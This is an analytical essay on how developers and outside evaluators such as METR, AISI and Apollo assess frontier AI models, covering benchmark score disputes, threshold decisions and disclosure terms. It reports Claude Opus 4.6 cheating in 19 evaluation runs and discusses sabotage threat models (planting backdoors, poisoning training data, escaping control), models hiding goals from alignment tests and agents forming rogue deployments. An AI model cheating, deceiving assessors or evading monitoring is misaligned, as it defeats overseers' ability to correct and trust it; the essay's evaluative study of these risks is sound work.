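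The same reasoning makes the "not reached" verdict on self-improvement look less suspicious. For a High rating in that domain, the framework requires only High-standard security controls, which Astra already needs because of its cyber and biology ratings. OpenAI would therefore have avoided almost no extra requirements under its own rules by denying that Astra was High. A Critical rating in self-improvement would restrict OpenAI far more, since the 2025 framework again calls for a halt to development.

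### What a reader can't check

OpenAI withholds the names of the products Astra broke into, the detailed configurations and how the exploits work, because some systems may still be vulnerable. This is a good reason for secrecy, but it should matter less over time because OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, who can confirm them and publish fixes. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes for the flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found.

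A "not reached" finding is harder for outsiders to check. Readers of the Astra card can see the scores on the biological design tests, but they can't examine the unpublished data, run the version of the model that doesn't refuse, or find out whether a better harness would have raised the scores. In the debugging test, the bugs come from OpenAI's own experiments, so outsiders can't judge how hard they are or how much of real research they represent.

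The decision is also mostly hidden from the public. OpenAI's card publicly summarizes an internal report on safeguards. That report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. OpenAI employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The framework doesn't give the public this right, so outsiders may not learn whether members of the group disagreed or whether the evidence changed anyone's mind.

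Even the group's current role is unclear. Under the 2025 framework, it reviews a capabilities report on every covered model before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release, and says the company now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. But it says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That might refer to the extra decisions under the new process, or it might mean that some models no longer go to the group. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days earlier, introduced outside assessors who will look at alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but not at how the company decides that a model has reached a threshold.

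## Why developers' scores and outside scores differ

Anyone with access to a model can rerun a public benchmark, unlike OpenAI's internal debugging test. Epoch AI did so for eight models, each from a different developer, and found that the developers' own scores were mostly accurate.

The benchmark was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. For each developer, Epoch took the best model it had already tested itself and calculated

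$$z = \frac{\text{developer's score} - \text{Epoch's score}}{\text{standard error of Epoch's score}}$$

A value beyond about 2 in either direction would be significant at the usual 95% level. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, for example, and Epoch measured 84.5% with a standard error of 2.2 points, so $z$ is 0.55. None of the eight values went beyond 1. On average the developers' scores were 0.7 points higher than Epoch's. The largest excess was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, while the score for Mistral Large was 2.7 points lower than Epoch's. (Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed.)

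This is good evidence against large exaggeration on GPQA, but with standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a developer could inflate its score by 3 points without producing a significant result. GPQA scores are also unusually easy to reproduce, since the model only has to pick an answer. Long tasks with tools leave much more room for two honest evaluators to get different scores.

### Six things to check

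When two published scores for the same model disagree, a reader can check the possible causes in this order:

1. Did both sides test the same version of the model? A developer may have used an unreleased checkpoint or a variant tuned for the test. The gap then tends to appear on several benchmarks at once, and it remains when the outsider copies the developer's setup.
2. Did they use the same tasks? If not, their scores should still agree on the tasks they have in common. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3 but only 7.8% on the official leaderboard, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).
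3. Did they use the same harness? A weaker harness mostly lowers scores on long tasks that need memory or tools. The transcripts may show the model repeating work it has already done.
4. Was the budget the same? If one side's budget was too small, many of its runs will end at the limit, and its score will rise when it relaxes the limit. A footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* blames a 300-turn limit for GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 5.5% on a set of recent browser flaws. With looser limits the model scored 11.5%.
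5. Did they score the runs in the same way? One side may report the best of several attempts and the other the average. If scoring is the cause, the two sides would give different scores to identical transcripts.
6. Is the gap larger than the statistical error? If each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the gap has to be about 5.5 points to be significant. A smaller one may vanish or change sign when someone repeats the runs.

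The sixth check is often the quickest, and it can make the others unnecessary. If a gap remains after all six, misreporting becomes a serious possibility. Contamination usually doesn't cause such a gap, because it raises both sides' scores on the same tasks.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, when most rivals scored around 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured about 10%. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI tested a prerelease version of o3 and that the number of problems changed between the two tests, so the scores are not directly comparable.

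Chance can't explain the difference. Even with only 150 problems on each side, the standard error of the gap would be about 4.3 points, and the gap was at least 15. The new problems probably can't explain all of it either. If Epoch had only added problems, and o3 had failed every new one, the set would have had to grow to two and a half times its size to lower the score from 25% to 10%. The change of model probably accounts for some of the gap, and OpenAI may also have used a stronger harness or a larger budget.

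Both scores could therefore be accurate. But a customer who relied on the December figure would have expected much more from o3 than the released model delivered.

OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and owned its content. BusinessGhana reports that critics objected because Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding only after the o3 announcement. The complaint was fair, though Epoch then published a score less than half of what OpenAI had claimed.

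Scores have since risen so far that the dispute is now only of historical interest. On the corrected version of Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest tier, OpenAI reports 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, though neither score is directly comparable with o3's.

### Two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on unpublished games in two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort:

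| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface and writes its own notes for later turns. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts the record when it gets long.

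The model, games and scoring are the same in both columns, so the harness is the obvious cause of the gap. Extra spending can't explain it, because the Provider Adapter runs cost less than the Standard harness runs at every level of effort. At maximum effort, they cost \$17,332, compared with \$26,098.

In the Standard column, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort. This odd result also points to memory. One possible explanation is that a model with its private reasoning turned off writes more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

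OpenAI had criticised the official harness in July, before Astra's release. It found that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, and its oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because its own products do.

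ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness gives developers a shared interface for fair comparison, and that a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI's settings are better for finding Astra's ceiling, because any customer can use them, but the Standard harness is better for ranking models from different developers. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them.

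OpenAI's launch post, however, compares scores from different harnesses. Its results table puts Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. A footnote explains that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness but doesn't mention that Sol ran in a different one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and admits that TNW's launch coverage had repeated it.

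When both models ran in the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, so Astra's score was eight times as high. If OpenAI's settings also roughly tripled Sol's score on the unpublished games, Sol would get about 22%, and Astra's score in the Provider Adapter would be between four and five times as high. Astra is far ahead in both comparisons, but OpenAI's table makes Astra's score look almost 13 times as high as Sol's.

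OpenAI also says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. That is reasonable for the Provider Adapter, where turning off Astra's reasoning lowers its score by only about three points, but wrong for the Standard harness, where Astra's best score is 37 points below the maximum and scores still differ between effort levels. ARC Prize accepts that Astra has met the challenge the benchmark was built to pose, but doesn't claim that the model is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much real work.

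A large gain on one benchmark may not carry over to others. OpenAI's own table includes the Intelligence Index, an average of many tests that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles. Astra scored 61.2 on the index, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9.

### When a developer reports its best result

In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that several numbers had changed within hours. A draft sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the published post gave a higher figure. OpenAI probably changed the score because ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, and the post says it reports the highest score at any effort.

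Reporting the highest score biases the result upward, though only slightly here. If six settings are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest will average about 1.3 standard deviations above the true value. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the bias is about 2.5 points.

Other changes are harder to explain. The score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83% the next day, and has since returned to 87.8%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the checkpoint, harness and run. The initial fall was larger than that, but the percentages are consistent with a set of 41 problems, in which case it would be a difference of only four problems. Some of the changes also helped OpenAI's rivals, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a medical benchmark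 in the revised post.

The bias grows when a developer can test many versions of a model. In 2025 this led to a dispute over LMArena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. BetaKit reports that *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, accused the site of letting large developers test many versions privately and withdraw the low scores. According to the paper, Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers also claimed that large developers' models appeared in more comparisons, which gave those companies more data.

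Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release would gradually correct this, unless the site kept counting the old ones. If the versions really differed, choosing the best one would be ordinary product development, and its higher rating would be deserved.

LMArena denied treating any developer unfairly, listed what it considered factual errors in the paper, and said its policy of allowing tests before release had been public for some time. The researchers had complained that only some developers knew they could test several versions at once, so publishing the policy addresses the complaint only if the policy made that option clear. Cohere had an interest in the outcome, since its model ranked 19th, but that doesn't make the statistical argument wrong.

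LMArena had already changed its rules over a more serious problem. Meta had submitted a version of Llama 4 tuned to please human voters, different from the one it released to the public. This fails the first check on the list, and more votes would not fix it. LMArena said that Meta's conduct "did not match what we expect from model providers". The researchers wanted further changes, including a cap on private versions, a ban on withdrawing scores, fairer selection of models for comparison, and more openness about which models the site removes.

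### How far DeepSeek V4 is behind

Even accurate scores can lead to different conclusions when each side chooses its own benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer's technical report on its open-weight model, estimates that V4-Pro trails the best models by about three to six months on standard reasoning benchmarks. V4 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which were four to five months old when it came out in April 2026, and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were about two months old. For this kind of test, DeepSeek's estimate is plausible and even a little modest.

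CAISI estimates the lag at about eight months, which makes V4 roughly as capable as GPT-5. It ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced the company's GPQA score, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain the difference. CAISI's estimate combines nine benchmarks in five domains. V4 scores 800 on the resulting scale and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 999, each with a margin of error of about 28 points. A gap of 200 points means the stronger model has three times the odds of solving a given task.

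The choice of tasks accounts for much of the disagreement. V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on a set of science problems and on all three mathematics tests, and came within a point of it on GPQA. But it did much worse on three others:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private puzzles | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench, CAISI's unpublished software test | 44% | 60% |
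| CAISI's hacking challenges | 32% | 46% |

DeepSeek may have trained V4 on material close to the public benchmarks. V4 may also be weaker at long tasks with tools, and DeepSeek admits that V4 is slightly behind the best closed models on such tasks. That weakness wouldn't explain the result on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of short puzzles. CAISI's results don't show how much each cause contributes.

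CAISI is a US agency comparing a Chinese model, V4, with American ones, so it helps that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. Its weighting still affects the overall score, because each domain counts equally and the three mathematics tests, where V4 did well, make up only a fifth of the total.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. On short tasks, V4 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models for hacking, so V4's lag on that range is more than seven months. AISI's headline estimate is four to seven months for V4 and another open model, GLM-5.2. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, and thinks its setup slightly underestimates open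 models.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by four months on average since January 2026, up from three months in its earlier estimate. These figures describe leading open models in general, so they can't confirm or refute DeepSeek's estimate for V4.

| Estimate by | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 on standard reasoning benchmarks | 3 to 6 months |
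| CAISI | V4 in five domains | About 8 months |
| AISI | V4 on short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | V4 on a long simulated attack | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading open-weight models, overall index | 4 months |

The length of a lag in months also depends on which releases an analyst uses to convert index points into time. Epoch's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. An analyst who used OpenAI's releases could convert the same 8 points into a lag twice as long.

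DeepSeek's estimate is fair for reasoning benchmarks but probably too short for V4's overall abilities. AISI's figures are more useful to network defenders than DeepSeek's or CAISI's because they indicate how soon attackers might be able to download a model as good at hacking as today's best. But AISI warns that the recent gap may not predict how quickly open models will match the large jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

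## When outsiders and developers judge a dangerous capability differently

A developer and an outside evaluator may agree on a model's score, such as 3 successes in 10 attempts at a dangerous task, but still disagree about what it means.

The developer may read its threshold as requiring a model that succeeds reliably, while the evaluator thinks occasional success is enough because an attacker can keep trying. They may also have different routes to harm in mind. The developer might be thinking of an amateur who needs help with everything, and the evaluator of a skilled team that needs help with one step. They may want different margins for error. When a model has been tested only a few times, its true success rate is uncertain, and a cautious evaluator will plan for a high one. They may also disagree about whether the developer has to show that the model is safe or the evaluator has to show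 that it is dangerous.

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in spring 2026, and the main issue in both was the burden of proof. Both times, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but objected to how Anthropic had reached it.

### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic reported on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, such as the model planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of later models, or escaping the company's control. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

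For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the full text of its report, including five passages it had removed from the public version, and a draft of its own internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR found that the removed passages had little influence on its conclusions.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. Its verdicts on the four general claims behind that conclusion were more mixed:

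| Anthropic's claim | METR's position | METR's rating of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous goals of its own | Mostly agrees | Significant issues |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agrees | Sufficient |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | Significant issues |
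| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Agrees | Significant issues |

Finding no evidence of dangerous goals means little if the model could have hidden them. Suppose the assessment catches a model with dangerous goals with probability $d$, and never raises a false alarm about a safe one. Then a clean result changes the odds that the model is dangerous as follows:

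$$\text{odds after} = (1 - d) \times \text{odds before}$$

An assessment that catches 90% of dangerous models cuts the odds to a tenth, while one that catches half only halves them. METR and Anthropic mainly disagreed, in effect, about how large $d$ is.

METR expected that models could recognise many test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected Opus 4.6's behaviour. METR also listed examples of misbehaviour, some of which the assessment had missed. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. None of the examples shows that Opus 4.6 has a coherent harmful aim, but METR's doubt is reasonable because an assessment that misses minor misbehaviour could also miss something worse.

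METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do on its own. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that three had originally thought it likely and two had thought it already possible, and that all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

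Anthropic resolved some of METR's objections privately. Anthropic had tested how well Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and in one reply it told METR that this test had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. The reply made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

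Anthropic revised the report six days after METR sent its draft review. METR then dropped two of its eight significant objections and six minor ones. The two significant objections were that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main source of misalignment, when earlier stages of training could also cause it, and that Anthropic hadn't spelled out which capabilities a model would need for sabotage. METR kept its objection about artificial test scenarios. Anthropic had enough time to improve its argument in six days, but probably not to run new experiments.

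METR published reviews of both versions of the report and recommends that readers use the earlier review, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it (METR, 2026).

### Automated research and a survey of 16 people

The same survey was central to METR's next review, published in May. The review covered the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That section addresses the concern that a model able to do research without people could rapidly advance dangerous technologies, including AI itself. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in key fields, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low.

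For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the survey questions, summaries of its follow-ups with employees, an internal review, and some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

The wording of the survey made its results less convincing. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would have reported the same result. Employees also read in the survey's opening line that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and one table of questions covered capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that employees could judge such questions accurately, because it had found in its own trials that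 developers misjudge how much AI helps them.

METR also learned that one of the five employees Anthropic had followed up with never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this as a "no". In fact, 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had read only summaries of the conversations.

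A more important disagreement was about the route to harm. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but it was uncertain whether the first implied the second. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the research direction, progress could speed up enormously without full automation.

METR's later findings at Anthropic make this objection look stronger. The Indian Express reports that by October 2026 progress at the company was about twice as fast as a year earlier, but human researchers remained in control and mostly used AI as a research assistant.

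METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the original report. It was persuaded by its own evaluations and by the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6 as of May, but those months of use could not have informed the decision to release the model in February. By May, Anthropic had also announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which METR's review doesn't cover.

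METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer and to make clear that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements to the software around the model. METR's updated review therefore dropped one of five significant objections and one minor objection. The other objections to the survey remained because Anthropic couldn't fix them by rewording its report.

METR recommended that future surveys include more participants, use neutral wording, and either offer an answer such as "below 1%" or let participants enter any percentage. It also suggested that Anthropic track algorithmic efficiency and spending on research. Anthropic shared data on both for METR's assessment in the autumn.

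### What METR checked for Claude Opus 5.5

In September the dispute turned to the pace of research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company found no sustained AI-driven doubling of that pace, and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination".

METR's evaluation gives that statement only weak support. METR had API access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days. It examined whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR calls the evaluation preliminary and says it was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR drafted the summary in the system card, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

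A finding can be consistent with a claim without being strong evidence for it. According to Mowshowitz, the card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The true figure could then be 1.6, which is less than a doubling, or 2.2, which is more. Reading "consistent" as outside confirmation that Anthropic was below its threshold credits METR with a check it didn't claim to make.

### A threshold that Anthropic may already have crossed

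In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because its best task-based tests had become saturated. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report covers the situation up to 15 July.

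In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it disagreed about what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold", because it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed its policy's threshold for AI speeding up AI research. By her summary, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the increase is plausibly attributable to AI doing that research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had not seen the redacted evidence.

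Doubling the overall pace of progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, because they are only one source of progress. Finding improvements takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't grow any faster, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Under this very simple model, AI could transform a company's research before the overall pace has doubled.

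Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on how one reads the definition. METR's best estimate is that overall progress had roughly doubled by October, which is right at the threshold. Counting only AI's share of the increase, or assuming a faster earlier rate, would put Anthropic below it. But the words "or expect" make the threshold easier to reach, because Anthropic could cross it by forecasting a doubling before the data show one. The case that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July is weaker, because METR's estimate is for October.

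The margin of error matters here too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a confidence interval that, read loosely as a probability distribution, implies roughly an even chance that the true speed-up was more than twofold.

An even chance that Anthropic has crossed the threshold isn't proof, but a warning is most useful before there is proof. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold. These precautions are expensive, but a false alarm would probably do less damage than failing to notice that the threshold had been crossed.

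Developers and evaluators agree more easily when a model is far below a threshold. Even at the upper end of METR's range, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was so short that rewording a threshold or rescoring a few runs could not have changed METR's conclusion that the risk was low.

### Whether outside findings change decisions

Anthropic's position changed in November. In the same week as METR's review, the company said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report in the coming weeks on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

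This is the closest any case here comes to an outside finding changing a developer's classification. But Anthropic already had all the data it shared with METR, so it may have reached the same view on its own. "May imminently meet" also doesn't mean that Anthropic has met the threshold.

METR's findings on Opus 4.6 changed neither the release nor Anthropic's conclusion about risk. The model had been public for weeks before the first review appeared and for about three months before the second. METR had also agreed that the risk was very low, so its criticism gave Anthropic no reason to withdraw the model.

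Outside findings may have more effect on safeguards. In April 2026 AISI found a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final configuration.

A fix can be incomplete or create a new weakness, so evaluators need to re-test the exact version that customers will use, and developers have to leave time for this before launch. If they don't, the system card should state which version the outsiders tested and that only the developer has checked the fix.

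The table below also includes GPT-5.6 Sol, where METR accepted OpenAI's claim although its own measurement gave little support for it.

| Developer's claim | Outside finding | Kind of disagreement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | METR agreed, but doubted that the alignment assessment would catch hidden goals | Burden of proof | Anthropic revised its report; METR dropped two of eight significant objections |
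| Risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | METR agreed, but only because of evidence from outside the report | Burden of proof; route to harm | METR expected two corrections; the conclusion stood |
| GPT-5.5's safeguards no longer have the weakness AISI found | AISI couldn't verify the final configuration | Burden of proof | OpenAI released the model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol is below Critical in self-improvement | METR agreed, relying on the long-term trend and OpenAI's benchmark scores | None | The rating stood |
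| Anthropic's models in July 2026 were below its acceleration threshold | METR thought they had plausibly crossed it, but agreed that the risk was low | Meaning of the threshold; margin for error | Anthropic later said it "may imminently meet" the threshold; no established link to METR's review |
| No sustained doubling of pace due to AI as of Claude Opus 5.5 | METR tested related claims, but didn't set out to verify the threshold | None stated | Anthropic released the model and called external findings "consistent" |

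## What an outside evaluator may see and publish

Readers know about METR's objections to Anthropic's staff survey because Anthropic let METR publish them. A stricter contract could have prevented METR from disclosing the same objections. The terms an evaluator accepts before starting work therefore affect how many disputes the public hears about.

These terms can also make agreement look more common than it is. Suppose a share $q$ of outside evaluations contradict the developer, and developers block a share $b$ of those. The share of published evaluations that contradict the developer is then

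$$\frac{q(1-b)}{1-qb}$$

If 30% of evaluations contradict the developer and developers block 80% of those, only about 8% of the published evaluations contain a contradiction. A reader would think that outsiders nearly always agree with developers. If evaluators could at least disclose that a developer had blocked publication, the reader would know that 24 of every 100 evaluations were missing, though not what they found.

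### What the evaluator can see

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol from outside OpenAI. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and to a version that refuses fewer requests, let it read the model's raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire about key safety claims.

This kind of access helps evaluators measure what a finished model can do, but it is much less useful for finding out whether training rewarded the model for hiding misbehaviour. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version won't be enough to assess scheming, and that a third party should also examine the training run. The third party would look at intermediate checkpoints, the training tasks and rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

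METR had broader access for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to the *Progress Report* (METR, 2026), METR could use the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received non-public information about how the companies used them. The companies also told METR privately about incidents in which agents had misbehaved. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents.

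METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR says the depth of its access let it state this without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies and a public report of more than 300 pages covering all of them, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. This arrangement probably made it easier to persuade four competitors to take part, but a disagreement between METR and one of them might appear only in a private report.

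### What the developer can keep out of print

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR and OpenAI informally understood that this review was only a check for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

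OpenAI's right to block publication matters because METR relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI provided. If those scores had been confidential and had suggested that the model was Critical, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that conclusion.

METR can freely publish anything based only on information that is now public, and once a model is on sale, it can test the model again like any other customer. A developer's right to block publication therefore matters most for internal scores, raw reasoning and incident reports, which outsiders can't get in any other way.

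METR and Redwood Research accepted tighter limits on publication in a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices and had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions, so readers can't judge how much is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

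Apollo Research's November agreement with OpenAI is better on this point. Under its main terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's records. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it couldn't disclose that the system had been off.

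| Evaluation | What the evaluator could see | What the developer could remove | What the evaluator could say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports | Full text, including passages cut from the public version | Passages in Anthropic's own report | Whether the cuts affected METR's view |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Two versions of the model, raw reasoning, answers to questions | Confidential details and, legally, conclusions that relied on them | That OpenAI had this right, and that METR changed no conclusions |
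| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some staff | Sensitive information in the public summary | Nothing about the redactions independently |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and approved staff | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions, and that OpenAI declined to attest to something |

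The ban on removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable may be hard to enforce. Most unfavourable findings about a company's internal systems also involve confidential information, so OpenAI will usually have another reason to remove them. OpenAI can also withhold material before Apollo sees it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists the permitted grounds as technical infeasibility, security risks and protection of intellectual property, and also reports a promise not to hide data because it looks bad. Apollo's right to describe the effect of redactions is a stronger protection, because it doesn't require anyone to prove OpenAI's motive.

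Another solution is to let the evaluator read everything and vouch for the redactions. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage risk, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Readers still have to trust METR, but that is easier than trusting the company that made the redactions. The method works less well when the redacted material is important, as it was in METR's October assessment of Anthropic.

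### Good reasons for secrecy

The Straits Times reports that developers worry evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. The concern is reasonable, because the same few organisations work with several competitors. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR held confidential information from four competing developers at once.

Some precautions against leaks don't restrict an evaluator's conclusions. OpenAI's devices never left the premises during the pilot. Apollo Research limits sensitive information to as few of its people as practical. A right to block conclusions protects the developer further, but it also lets the developer suppress criticism, so it needs a stronger justification.

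Safety can also require secrecy. In a post that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, while withholding details such as hazardous biological data or working jailbreaks. An evaluator can withhold such details and still report that a model failed a test, or that the evaluator and the developer disagree.

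Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside evaluation has to protect the privacy of both developers and evaluators. Evaluators need to protect the test questions they hold back, because a developer that sees them may train later models on them, even by accident.

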